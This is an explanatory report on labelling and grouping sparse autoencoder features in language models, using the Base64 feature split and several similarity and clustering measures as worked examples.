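# Labelling families of dictionary features instead of single features

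## What are dictionary features, and why would anyone label them in groups?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rewrite the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The set is the SAE's dictionary, and each direction in it is a feature. Many features match something a person can name, such as text in Arabic script or mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and a feature's label is a short description of what it matches. The largest dictionaries hold millions of features, far more than anyone can read, so one response is to group similar features and label the groups.

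### From activations to features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer model in which this list has 512 numbers, one per neuron. Finding the texts that make one number large and looking for what they share usually fails to explain the neuron. For example, one neuron in that model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. When an annotator scored neurons for interpretability, the median score was zero, which meant that he could not form a hypothesis about what the neuron responds to. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own combination of neurons.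 This works as long as few of those things occur at once.

An SAE tries to recover those combinations. It approximates an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ as

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where $\mathbf{b}$ is a fixed offset, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is a number, zero or positive, for how strongly that feature is active on this input. To get $f_i$, the encoder multiplies the vector by learned weights, adds a learned constant and sets any negative result to zero. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained their SAEs to minimise the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty, $\lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$, which grows with the total activation and so pushes most features to zero. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling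 Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, imposed sparsity directly: they kept the $k$ largest activations on each input, with $k$ between 16 and 128, and zeroed the rest.

An invented example shows what the penalty does. The activation vector has two numbers, the offset is zero, and the dictionary holds three directions of length 1: (1, 0) for French text, (0, 1) for legal text and (0.6, 0.8) for French legal text. The vector (3, 4) is 3 times the French direction plus 4 times the legal one, and it is also 5 times the French legal direction. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the activations add up to 7 with the two broad features and 5 with the single narrow one, so the penalty is lower for the narrow feature. For the vector (5, 4), the lowest total is 7, from 2 times the French direction plus 5 times the French legal one, compared with 9 without the narrow feature. On (3, 4) the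 French feature has an activation of zero although the text is French, a side effect that researchers call feature absorption.

Real dictionaries are much larger. Bricken and colleagues trained some with 512 features and some with 131,072. Templeton and colleagues trained three on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* describes one with 16 million features, trained on OpenAI's GPT-4. In the 34-million-feature dictionary, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million to label. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, which is a manageable list for a reader who only wants to understand that token, but a reader who wants to know what the whole dictionary contains would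 have to go through all 12 million.

### How a machine writes and scores a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open pipeline for labelling features one at a time. They ran the model over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they gave a second language model, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. They asked it for a short description of the pattern, which became the feature's label.

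To score it, they gave a scorer model the label and a shuffled batch of five other excerpts, some of which activate the feature and some of which do not. The scorer answers 1 or 0 for each. This test is called detection, and its score is the share of correct answers. They tested each label on 100 activating and 100 non-activating excerpts, so guessing would score about 0.5. They drew the activating excerpts evenly from ten bands of activation strength, because a label can fit the strongest cases and miss the weak ones. In a companion test called fuzzing, the scorer sees excerpts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places.

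A label can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, gave an example in a July 2024 blog post of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad and produces false positives, while "stop after don't" is too narrow and misses the cases after "won't". A label's score also depends on which excerpts the labelling model is given. For a feature concerned with buffers, Paulo and colleagues got a detection score of 0.74 when the model was given only the strongest activations and 0.93 when it was given the whole range, which included "buff" and "Buffy". For a feature about food and leftovers, the strongest activations gave the higher score, 0.89, while the whole range gave 0.54, hardly better than guessing.

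The median scores of Paulo and colleagues were as follows.

| What the labels describe | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels, as a baseline | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Neurons of Gemma 2 9B (32 most active per token) | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| SAE with 16,000 features, Gemma 2 9B | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| SAE with 131,000 features, Gemma 2 9B | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| SAE with 262,000 features, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.83 | 0.81 |
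| 100 features labelled by a person | 0.74 | 0.75 |

SAE features are easier to label than neurons, and on these tests people write labels no better than machines do. Although the medians don't show it, many labels are weak: a quarter of those for the 131,000-feature dictionary had detection scores of 0.63 or less. Some features score low because the text that activates them has no simple description. Paulo and colleagues found one, with a detection score of 0.6, that makes the model produce words about reputation. A label for such a feature should describe its effect on the output.

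A more awkward problem with the high scores is that a label can be much too broad and still pass. Most features are active on less than 0.1% of the text, so randomly chosen non-activating excerpts are nearly always about something unrelated. Paulo and colleagues point to earlier work in which a significant fraction of labels did not distinguish a feature from others with similar directions, so those labels were in effect already group labels.

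### What labelling costs

Writing labels by machine is cheap. EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods. Paulo and colleagues later put the price at $200 per million features. Scoring a label by detection with 100 excerpts costs about thirty times as much as writing one, at $588 per 100,000 features. At those rates, labelling every feature in the 34-million-feature dictionary would cost less than $7,000, and scoring every label by detection would cost about $200,000. These figures are rough because the prices come from work on smaller models and leave out the cost of running the large model itself, but a well-funded laboratory could afford them.

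Writing labels may come to take even less work. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model to write a label from a feature's decoder direction alone, without collecting excerpts. Their best version agreed with the reference label on 56.1% of a test set of 1,000 features with high-quality references, while a version built on a much smaller model and a late layer stayed below 7%. The references came from activating excerpts, so agreement does not prove that a label is right. Meng and colleagues also list faults that other researchers have found in excerpt-based labels, including that some are too broad and some miss what a feature does to the output.

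Checking labels by hand is slow. Bricken and colleagues had one annotator score 162 features and neurons without knowing which was which, and they called the method labour intensive. Paulo and colleagues collected human ratings for 81 labels across 700 excerpts. The rank correlation with those ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection, so the machine scores are useful for sorting out bad labels but a poor replacement for a human reader when a particular label matters. At one minute each, checking the 12 million live features in the 34-million-feature dictionary would take 200,000 hours, or about a hundred working years.

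Most checkers would fail to recognise some patterns however long they looked. Bricken and colleagues report features that made no sense to them until they inspected them more deeply. This can easily happen with Base64, an encoding of binary data as ordinary characters, because one string looks much like another to an untrained eye. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on 272,000 astrophysics abstracts, and a plausible but wrong label for a niche feature there would probably get past anyone who is not an astronomer. The right expert may be hard to find, and nobody knows which expert to ask until someone has some idea of what the feature is about.

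Grouping does little to reduce computing costs, and may raise them, because someone still has to measure and compare all the features. But it can save human effort. If the 12 million live features fell into families of 100, a checker would have 120,000 family labels to review. At a minute each, that would take one working year instead of a hundred. A family also gives a puzzling feature some context. If its neighbours all concern text encodings, that is a good hint about whom to ask. Both benefits depend on the members being alike in the respect the reader cares about. A checker who approves a family label after looking at five members is assuming that it also fits the other 95.

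### Families, coarse labels and hierarchies

In this report, a family is a set of features grouped because they are similar by some stated measure. The literature often uses the word more narrowly. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) uses it for units that tend to activate together. O'Neill and colleagues use it for a broad parent feature with several narrower children, all within one SAE. This differs from feature splitting, in which a broad feature in a small dictionary is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary.

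Different measures can give different families. Bricken and colleagues found that features with similar meanings have decoder directions at small angles to each other, so direction is one natural measure, and co-activation is another. One of their larger dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the", each in its own kind of context. Two of these could point in nearly the same direction but never be active on the same token, so they would be grouped together by direction but not by co-activation.

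A coarse label, such as "text-encoding features", covers a whole family of features. It is less specific than a label for a single feature. If a member of the family is active, the reader learns that the text has to do with encodings, but not which encoding or what the model is doing with it.

A hierarchy adds levels of parent and child features. *A is for Absorption* (2024) gives a strict definition, in which one feature is the parent of another if it is active every time the child is. The invented dictionary above has no hierarchy by that definition. French legal text is a kind of French text, but on the vector (3, 4) the narrow feature was active and the French feature was not. A hierarchy built from the meanings of labels can therefore differ from one built from activation records, even for the same features.

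The shape of the grouping also determines where a reader can find a feature. A flat clustering has no levels and puts each feature in exactly one group, so the French legal feature goes with either the French features or the legal ones. A tree puts groups inside larger groups, but each still has only one parent. If the tree files the feature under law, someone who opens the French branch will miss it. A graph in which a child may have several parents can list the feature under both. However, the families then overlap, so their sizes no longer add up to the size of the dictionary, and there is no longer a single place to mark a feature as reviewed.

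## What did the Base64 features show about broad and narrow reading?

An early argument for reading a dictionary broadly first and narrowly afterwards rests on a single case, which Bricken and colleagues described in October 2023. They trained dictionaries of different sizes on a one-layer model. The smallest had one feature for Base64 strings, the next largest had three, and the one after that had many more. One of the three made no sense until somebody decoded the strings.

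### How Base64 works

Base64 writes arbitrary data using only 64 ordinary characters, so that the data can pass through systems built for plain text. *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) describes how the encoder takes three eight-bit bytes, splits the 24 bits into four groups of six, reads each group as a number from 0 to 63 and looks up the character for that number. The numbers 0 to 25 stand for A to Z, 26 to 51 for a to z, 52 to 61 for the digits 0 to 9, 62 for + and 63 for /.

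The word "foo", which programmers use as a placeholder, can be encoded by hand:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Three letters as bytes | 01100110 01101111 01101111 |
| The same bits in groups of six | 011001 100110 111101 101111 |
| The groups as numbers | 25, 38, 61, 47 |
| The characters for those numbers | Z, m, 9, v |

Base64 turns "foo" into "Zm9v". Hexadecimal is a simpler encoding that turns every four bits into one of 16 characters, 0 to 9 and A to F, so "foo" becomes "666F6F". Both encodings work on any data, so a long Base64 string may contain a picture, a cryptographic key or a page of English.

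### One feature becomes three

Bricken and colleagues give their features names such as A/0/45, in which the letter stands for the model, the middle number for the dictionary and the last number for the feature. These are the encoding features they describe:

| Dictionary | Feature | Active on |
|---|---|---|
| 512 features | A/0/45 | Apparently every token of a Base64 string |
| 512 features | A/0/119 | Hexadecimal strings |
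| 4,096 features | A/1/2357 | Base64, mostly letters |
| 4,096 features | A/1/2364 | Base64, mostly digits |
| 4,096 features | A/1/1544 | Base64 that decodes to ordinary text |
| 4,096 features | A/1/3817 | Hexadecimal strings |

Together, the three Base64 features in the larger dictionary seem to cover what A/0/45 covered alone. They also have similar effects on the model's output, all making plausible Base64 fragments such as "zf", "mF" and "Gp" more likely to come next. The dictionary with 16,384 features splits Base64 further.

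When the researchers saw that A/1/2357, which they had taken for the Base64 feature, did not fire on some Base64 strings, they wanted to know why, and what the other two features did.

The difference between letters and digits came from the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens before the model reads it. This tokenizer joins neighbouring digits, so it would cut "Bq89mp" into "Bq", "89" and "mp", and would never produce "8" and "9" as separate tokens. The token after a single-digit token therefore cannot be a digit, even when the string itself is random. The outputs fit this explanation, because A/1/2364 raises the probability of much the same tokens as A/1/2357 but raises digits far less. A co-author who posts as thebasepoint (2023) wrote that the two sets of predictions were highly correlated apart from ten exceptions.

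### Finding the feature for encoded text

A/1/1544 had no obvious rule. It was active on some Base64 strings but not on others that looked just the same. The clue was its strong response to the token "ICAgICAg". A space is the byte 00100000, so three spaces, split into groups of six bits, give 001000, 000010, 000000 and 100000. Those are the numbers 8, 2, 0 and 32, which Base64 writes as "ICAg". The token therefore encodes six spaces in a row, which is common in computer code because programmers indent lines with spaces.

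According to thebasepoint, Brian Chen, another author, noticed "ICAg". He then ran the feature's examples through a Base64 decoder, and every one came out as readable text, usually code. Bricken and colleagues report in the paper that the top examples for A/1/1544 contained stretches that decode to ASCII, the standard code for English letters, digits and punctuation. None of the top examples for A/1/2357 or A/1/2364 did.

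Base64 works in groups of four characters, so a decoder that starts one character late produces nonsense, and an excerpt cut from the middle of a string doesn't show where a group begins. The researchers therefore chose, in each example, the stretch that decoded to the most printable characters. This makes the test more likely to find text, so its failure to find any for the other two features is more informative. Long readable stretches are also unlikely to occur by chance. Only 95 of the 256 possible bytes are printable ASCII characters, so twelve random bytes would all be printable about once in 150,000 tries. The evidence is weaker on coverage, because the comparison in the paper uses only top examples and the claim that every example decoded cleanly comes from the thread.

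A one-layer model can separate encoded text from other encoded data without decoding anything. Every ASCII byte starts with a zero bit, so when a group of four Base64 characters encodes ASCII text, its first character is always one of A to Z or a to f. With random data, this happens only half the time. Common sequences such as "ICAg" also help identify encoded text. The feature may respond to regularities of this kind, which a network can easily pick up even though they are hard for a person to see.

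Explaining the digit feature required knowing how the tokenizer treats numbers, and explaining A/1/1544 required recognising encoded spaces and knowing how to align a decoder. A reader without either kind of specialist knowledge would probably have labelled all three features "Base64 strings". That label could easily have passed a detection test, because such tests seldom expose labels that are too broad.

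### A test that was too broad

Bricken and colleagues also wrote a computational test for Base64, so that they could compare A/1/2357 with something other than their own impressions. For a string $s$, the test computes

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Base64})}{P(s)}$$

The numerator is the probability of getting $s$ by picking Base64 characters at random, which is 1/64 for each character. A character outside the Base64 alphabet gets a probability of one in ten billion, so a string containing one is almost ruled out. The denominator is the probability of $s$ in ordinary text, estimated by multiplying together the frequencies of its tokens. Each token's score is the highest among the strings that end at that token.

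This example uses invented token frequencies. The string "Zm9v" has a probability of about 6 in 100 million under the Base64 hypothesis. If the tokenizer splits it into three tokens that each make up one in 10,000 tokens of ordinary text, the denominator is one in a trillion and the score is about 11. The word "with" has the same probability under the Base64 hypothesis because it also consists of four characters from the Base64 alphabet. But if it makes up one in 200 tokens of ordinary text, its score is about −11.

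The correlation between this test and the activity of A/1/2357 was only 0.38, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Similar tests for Arabic script and DNA sequences had correlations of 0.74 and 0.8 with their features. The researchers attributed the low correlation mostly to the test, though on its own it would have suggested that "Base64" was a poor label. Hexadecimal strings such as "666F6F" score highly on the test because they use only characters that Base64 also uses and are rare in ordinary text. But the model has a separate feature for them, A/1/3817, and A/1/2357 is correctly inactive on them. The split into three features must also lower the correlation, since the test counts the digits in Base64 strings, which mostly activate A/1/2364.

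### What the label "text-encoding features" would leave out

Suppose someone grouped all four encoding features of the 4,096-feature dictionary into one family labelled "text-encoding features". The label would be true of each feature in one sense, because each is active on data written out as characters. It would be enough for a reader who only wanted to know whether a passage contained encoded data.

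The label is already broader than any feature in the smallest dictionary, where Base64 and hexadecimal have separate features. It is also ambiguous, because "text encoding" can mean writing data as text, which fits all four features, or encoding a piece of text, which fits only A/1/1544. It is unclear, too, which features the label should cover. In the same dictionary, A/1/1016 is active on the first half of Hebrew characters that the tokenizer splits in two, and it predicts the bytes that complete them. Unicode, the system behind those bytes, is also a text encoding, but few people looking for Base64 would want A/1/1016 in the list.

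Some of the missing distinctions matter more than others. Most readers don't need the one between letters and digits, which is a by-product of the tokenizer. The difference between Base64 and hexadecimal matters to anyone who wants to decode the string. The most serious omission is whether the string contains readable text, because that information would help a monitor find hidden messages. Grouping features by decoder direction would probably hide all of these distinctions, because the three Base64 features have similar decoder directions. Their encoder weights, which determine when each is active, differ more.

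### Two proposals for reading a large dictionary

Bricken and colleagues drew two proposals from cases like this one. The first is that a small dictionary may serve as a "summary" of a large one. They conjecture that a dictionary of unlimited size would recover an ideal set of features, many of them in tight clusters. A dictionary too small to hold them all would then have one feature covering roughly a whole cluster, with some loss of precision. If so, choosing exactly the right size matters less than it seems to, because each size describes the features usefully at its own level of detail.

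The second proposal is to read a coarse set of features first, to learn what categories of behaviour the model has, and then a finer set to study a category in detail. The researchers thought this might suit larger models, which would have very many features. It saves time even on the smaller model studied here, since at a minute per feature, 512 features take less than nine hours to read and 4,096 take about 68.

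The Base64 case supports the first proposal fairly well. A/0/45 responded to about the same text as its three successors together, and a reader who saw only the small dictionary would have correctly concluded that the model has a feature for Base64.

It is less encouraging about the second, because nothing in the small dictionary gave a reason to look further. A/0/45 was active on whole Base64 strings, with no gaps to explain. The puzzle appeared only in the larger dictionary, where A/1/2357 was inactive in places the researchers expected it to be active. They stress how much the finding surprised them, and ask who would have known that the model separates kinds of Base64 string. Reading from coarse to fine therefore works well for someone who already has a reason to study encodings closely, but someone who opens only the families that look important could miss A/1/1544.

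These findings come from one case in a model with 512 neurons, and the researchers say they chose features for close study partly because the features were easy to test. However, a second model, trained from a different random starting point, had a feature whose activity correlated at 0.85 with that of A/1/2357, and the team had earlier found a Base64 neuron in a different kind of small model. Other models are therefore likely to have Base64 features, but those features may not split in the same way. The mathematics features in the same paper split less tidily.

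### Encoding features in larger models

Much larger models also have features for encoded strings. Many are listed on Neuronpedia, a public website where people can search more than 50 million features and other directions by the meaning of their labels. The site includes dictionaries from Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a collection for the Gemma 3 models. In a 65,000-feature dictionary for the 27-billion-parameter model, one feature has the machine-written label "base64 and hex strings". If the label is right, this feature covers what took two features in the smallest dictionary of 2023, but nobody has scored the label. A 262,000-feature dictionary for an earlier layer of the same model has a feature listed as "Base64 encoded strings". Because the two dictionaries describe different layers, the narrower label is not evidence that the broader feature split.

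Other entries show that a label can be coarse even for a single, ungrouped feature. Neuronpedia displays two labels, written by different language models, for one feature of the older Gemma 2 27B. One is "computational and technical terms", and the other describes chunks of Base64-style data. A search for Base64 would probably miss the feature if it had only the first label. Similarly, Neuronpedia lists a feature of Llama 3.1 8B both as "Code/configuration files" and as a detector of Base64-like data such as the contents of security certificates.

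Features with similar labels can also do different things. The Gemma 2 dictionary that contains the "computational and technical terms" feature also has one that Neuronpedia labels "base64 encoding". It makes the words "Sixty", "encoder" and "encode" more likely, which suggests that it concerns discussion of the encoding rather than encoded strings. Someone who sorted features by their labels would probably put it with the features for actual Base64 data.

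At least one large dictionary has a separate feature for hexadecimal. Neuronpedia describes a feature from an earlier layer of Gemma 2 27B as active on long identifiers made of hexadecimal digits. But none of these labels distinguishes encoded text from other encoded data. To find out whether any of the Base64 features behaves like A/1/1544, someone would have to decode its examples, as Chen did in 2023.

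## How are features sorted into families?

Sorting features into families requires a measure of how similar two features are and a procedure that uses those measurements to group them. The measure limits what a family's label can convey, because a label can only name what the members share. The procedure determines what happens to features that fit no family or fit two.

### Two ways to pair four features

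Suppose a dictionary has separate features for phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away passwords, news about phishing, ordinary email newsletters, and weather reports. Sorting by topic puts the two phishing features in the same family, while sorting by format puts phishing emails with newsletters and phishing news with weather reports.

The invented figures below show which pairing each measure produces. The numbers in each decoder direction stand for phishing, weather, email and reporting, in that order.

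| Feature | Decoder direction | Active on, out of 10,000 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) | 100 |
| Phishing news | (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8) | 200 |
| Newsletters | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1,000 |
| Weather reports | (0, 0.6, 0, 0.8) | 500 |

Some documents activate two features. Of these, 40 are articles that quote a scam email, and they activate both phishing features. The others are 30 phishing emails that imitate newsletters, 20 newsletters with news about phishing, and 50 newsletters with a weather forecast. No document activates the weather feature together with either phishing feature.

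### Comparing decoder directions

The cosine between two decoder directions is

$$\cos(i,j) = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{d}_j\|}$$

The cosine similarity between two features' decoder directions is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. It compares what the two features add to the activation vector, and it takes little compute because it needs only the SAE's weights. However, it doesn't measure when the features are active.

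In the example, phishing emails have a cosine of 0.8 with newsletters and only 0.36 with phishing news, while phishing news has a cosine of 0.64 with weather reports. The features therefore form two families based on format. This grouping depends on how much of each direction represents format. If the 0.6 and 0.8 components were swapped in the three directions that have them, the two phishing features would have a cosine of 0.64, phishing emails and newsletters would have a cosine of 0.6, and the features would be grouped by topic instead.

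The families also depend on the cut-off. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) clusters features from the language model Mistral 7B by linking every pair with a cosine of at least 0.5 and treating each connected set as a family. With the four features here, that rule gives the two format families. With a cut-off of 0.3, all four join into one family, because newsletters link to phishing emails, phishing emails to phishing news, and phishing news to weather reports. Newsletters and weather reports then share a family even though their cosine is zero.

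### Counting joint activity

Co-activation measures ignore directions and count how often two features are active together. If $n_i$ is the number of documents on which feature $i$ is active and $n_{ij}$ the number on which both are, the Jaccard similarity is

$$J_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij}}{n_i + n_j - n_{ij}}$$

which is the share of documents with either feature that have both. The phi coefficient also uses the documents with neither:

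$$\phi_{ij} = \frac{m_{11}m_{00} - m_{10}m_{01}}{\sqrt{n_i\,(N-n_i)\,n_j\,(N-n_j)}}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of documents, $m_{11}$ counts those with both features, $m_{00}$ those with neither, and $m_{10}$ and $m_{01}$ those with only one. Phi is zero when two features occur together exactly as often as they would by chance.

| Pair | Cosine | Jaccard | Phi | Simple matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
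| Phishing emails and phishing news | 0.36 | 0.154 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| Phishing emails and newsletters | 0.80 | 0.028 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| Phishing emails and weather reports | 0 | 0 | −0.02 | 0.94 |
| Phishing news and weather reports | 0.64 | 0 | −0.03 | 0.93 |
| Newsletters and weather reports | 0 | 0.034 | 0 | 0.86 |

Jaccard and phi both put the two phishing features together, so in this example both group by topic. They differ on newsletters, which Jaccard puts slightly closer to weather reports than to phishing emails, but only because newsletters and weather reports are both common. A tenth of the documents activate the newsletter feature and a twentieth activate the weather feature, so chance alone would produce the 50 documents that activate both.

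*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) compares these two measures with three others. The Dice score, $2n_{ij}/(n_i+n_j)$, always ranks pairs in the same order as Jaccard. The overlap coefficient divides $n_{ij}$ by the smaller of the two counts, so it reaches 1 whenever one feature is active only where the other is. The simple matching coefficient is the share of documents on which two features are both active or both inactive. It works poorly for sparse features because nearly all of them are inactive nearly all the time. In the last column of the table, it rates the phishing email feature as more similar to the weather report feature, with which it shares no documents, than to the newsletter feature.

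The families also depend on the size of the window used to count co-activation. An article that quotes a scam email probably activates the two phishing features on different tokens, so they would count as co-active by document but not by token. Li and colleagues counted within blocks of 256 tokens, which tends to group features that share a subject or a type of document, whereas counting token by token tends to group features that respond to the same words.

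### Finding a direction from child to parent

All the measures so far are symmetric, so they can't show which of two features is broader. Conditional activation probability can:

$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{n_{ij}}{n_i}$$

If a feature for gardening newsletters is active on 100 documents, and the general newsletter feature is active on 90 of them, the probability of the general feature given the gardening one is 0.9. If the general feature is active on 1,000 documents in total, the probability of the gardening feature given the general one is 90 out of 1,000, or 0.09. The higher value is the probability of the parent (the general feature) given the child (the gardening feature).

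Unlike phi, this measure does not correct for chance. The newsletter feature is active on a tenth of all documents, so its conditional probability given any unrelated feature would be about 0.1. Very common features can therefore look like parents of almost any other feature.

### Comparing labels and effects

A sentence-embedding model turns texts with similar meanings into similar vectors, so a researcher can use it to compare features by their labels alone. Yan, Liu and colleagues, in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, used this method to find features for chosen concepts among 65,000 per layer of Gemma 2 2B. By default, their tool keeps features whose labels score above 0.5 in similarity to the concept. The labels "phishing emails" and "news about phishing" would probably get similar vectors because they share an unusual word, which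 again gives a topic family.

This measure carries over every mistake in the labels, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge. It can also confuse different uses of a word. For example, a search for "fox" in their tool kept finding features for Fox News.

Features can also be alike in what they make the model write. Multiplying a decoder direction by the matrix that turns activations into predictions gives one number for each token in the vocabulary:

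$$\mathbf{e}_i = W_U\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Positive numbers in $\mathbf{e}_i$ mark tokens that feature $i$ makes more likely, and the cosine between $\mathbf{e}_i$ and $\mathbf{e}_j$ compares two features by their effects. Features for phishing emails and newsletters might both promote words such as "click" and "subscribe", which would put them in one format family. The calculation skips the layers between the feature and the output, so it is least reliable for features early in the model. Attribution patching accounts for those layers by using gradients to estimate a feature's influence on something later in the network, but it needs inputs to run on.

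Whichever measure the researcher uses, the members of a family will differ in something. A reader can't tell from the label "phishing" whether the text is a scam or an article about scams, or from the label "emails" whether it is a scam or a newsletter. Rewording the labels would not help, because these differences are between members of the same family.

### How far do directions and activity agree?

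Li and colleagues tested whether features that are active together also point in similar directions. They grouped the features by co-activation and separately by cosine similarity, then measured how much a feature's group in one sorting revealed about its group in the other. They also trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's co-activation group from its direction. The two tests beat randomised baselines by 954 and 74 standard deviations respectively. Measuring co-activation with phi gave the best match. With about 16,000 features, however, even weak agreement would be many standard deviations above chance, so these figures rule out chance but don't show that the two sortings are interchangeable.

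The measures can disagree on smaller groups. In a small test, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) compares five measures on nine features, the three best each for colours, days and temperature. Conditional co-activation and Ising couplings separate the three groups most clearly, while decoder cosine and the correlation of activation strengths fail to recover them. An Ising coupling is a number for each pair of features in a statistical model of which features are active together. It is positive if activity in one makes the other more likely, and negative if less likely. Strongly negative couplings are useful for finding features that are rarely active together, such as one for each weekday, which would have a Jaccard similarity near zero.

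Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, similarly found clusters in the activation patterns of features from the chess program Leela Chess Zero, but not in their decoder directions. Decoder directions seem adequate for dividing a dictionary roughly but unreliable for deciding which few features belong to one concept.

### Dense regions of decoder space

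HDBSCAN is a general clustering method that groups points that lie close together. Applied to decoder directions, it first finds the distance from each feature to one of its nearest neighbours, which is short in a crowded region and long in an empty one. It then treats any two features as no closer than the longer of their two neighbour distances, which moves isolated features further from the rest. It joins all the features with the shortest possible links and removes the links from longest to shortest. The groups that stay together over the widest range of distances become clusters if they meet a minimum size, and all other features count as noise.

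Some of the resulting families are easy to understand. In GPT-2 small, one has 17 features for compass directions, such as "northern" and "southern", and another has a feature for each weekday plus one for "yesterday". A third has five features for different uses of the word "side", which don't share a topic.

HDBSCAN left most features unclustered. It classed more than 90% of them as noise in every layer of Gemma 2 2B, and even in the best layer of GPT-2 small, it put only about 35% into clusters.

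### Trees of parents and children

O'Neill and colleagues built their families from conditional activation. Their SAEs describe whole abstracts, with a single embedding vector for each, so two features co-activate when they are active on the same abstract. Besides the astrophysics abstracts, they used 153,000 from computer science. The procedure has six steps:

1. Keep only features whose labels predict their activity well.
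2. For each pair, count the abstracts that activate both, and divide by the number that activate one of them.
3. Drop links with a value below 0.1.
4. Find the maximum spanning tree, which connects the features through the strongest links without forming a loop.
5. Point each link from the more common feature to the rarer one, and read off a family by starting at a feature with no parent and following the arrows.
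6. Remove the parents and rebuild the tree, for three rounds in all, then discard families that largely repeat others.

The median family had five to seven features, depending on the dictionary. In the two smaller astrophysics dictionaries, parents co-activated with their children about 11 times as often as the children did with each other, as expected if the children are separate subtopics. In the largest computer science dictionary, the ratio was only 1.22, so children co-activated with each other almost as often as with their parents.

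Only between 23% and 41% of features, depending on the dictionary, belonged to a family whose label passed O'Neill and colleagues' scoring test. The method's first step also throws out features that are hard to label, which are the ones for which the context of a family would be most useful.

### Lobes

Li and colleagues worked at a much coarser scale. They ran 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large collection of text and code, through Gemma 2 2B and recorded which of about 16,000 features in layer 12 were active in each block of 256 tokens. They ignored weak activations and computed a co-activation score for every pair of features. They then used spectral clustering, which gives strongly linked features similar coordinates, to divide the features into groups. They chose the number of groups by hand and called the groups lobes, by analogy with the brain.

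With two lobes, one covered code and mathematics and the other covered English text. With three, the English lobe mostly split into one part for short messages and dialogue and another for long scientific papers, a division that reflects format at least as much as topic. The code and mathematics lobe appeared with all five co-activation measures.

To name the lobes, the researchers processed another 10,000 documents and noted which lobe had the largest share of its features active in each block. The labels are therefore based on kinds of document. But three lobes average more than 5,000 features each, so a label such as "code and mathematics" is a very rough guide to any single feature.

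### A language model against optimal transport

A language model could also sort features using their descriptions. Cao, Do and Thai (2026) compared this approach with their own method in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*. They sorted features from circuits rather than from a whole dictionary. A circuit is a graph of the features, across many layers, that contribute to a particular answer.

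The method represents a feature by the contexts in which it is most active, weighted by activation strength. Each context is a point given by the model's internal activity at the token where the feature is active. The distance between two features is the least total movement needed to turn one set of weights into the other, where movement is the amount of weight moved times the distance it travels between points.

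For example, suppose the contexts lie on a line. Feature A has half its weight at 0 and half at 10, feature B has half at 1 and half at 11, and feature C has all its weight at 5. Turning A into B means moving all its weight a distance of 1, while turning A into C means moving it all a distance of 5, so A is closer to B. Comparing averages would instead match A with C, because both have an average position of 5.

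To test the groups, Cao and colleagues had a language model write a caption from half the members of each group. The model then had to use the caption to pick out one of the group's other members from among features of other groups. The scores below are averages over 200 circuits. The smaller circuits had 50 features in 5 groups, and the larger ones had 200 features in 20 groups.

| Basis of the grouping | Gemma 2 2B, 50 features | GPT-2 small, 50 features | Gemma 2 2B, 200 features | GPT-2 small, 200 features |
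|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Language model | 0.58 | 0.65 | Not run | Not run |
| Distance between decoder directions | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Cosine of decoder directions | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Attribution patching | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.65 |

Optimal transport performs slightly better than the language model, but the 90% confidence intervals overlap for both networks. The larger practical difference is that the 200-feature circuits did not fit into the language model's context window. Optimal transport would, however, take a lot of compute for a large dictionary, since 12 million features form about 72 trillion pairs. A researcher could reduce this by first using a faster measure to find likely neighbours and comparing only those.

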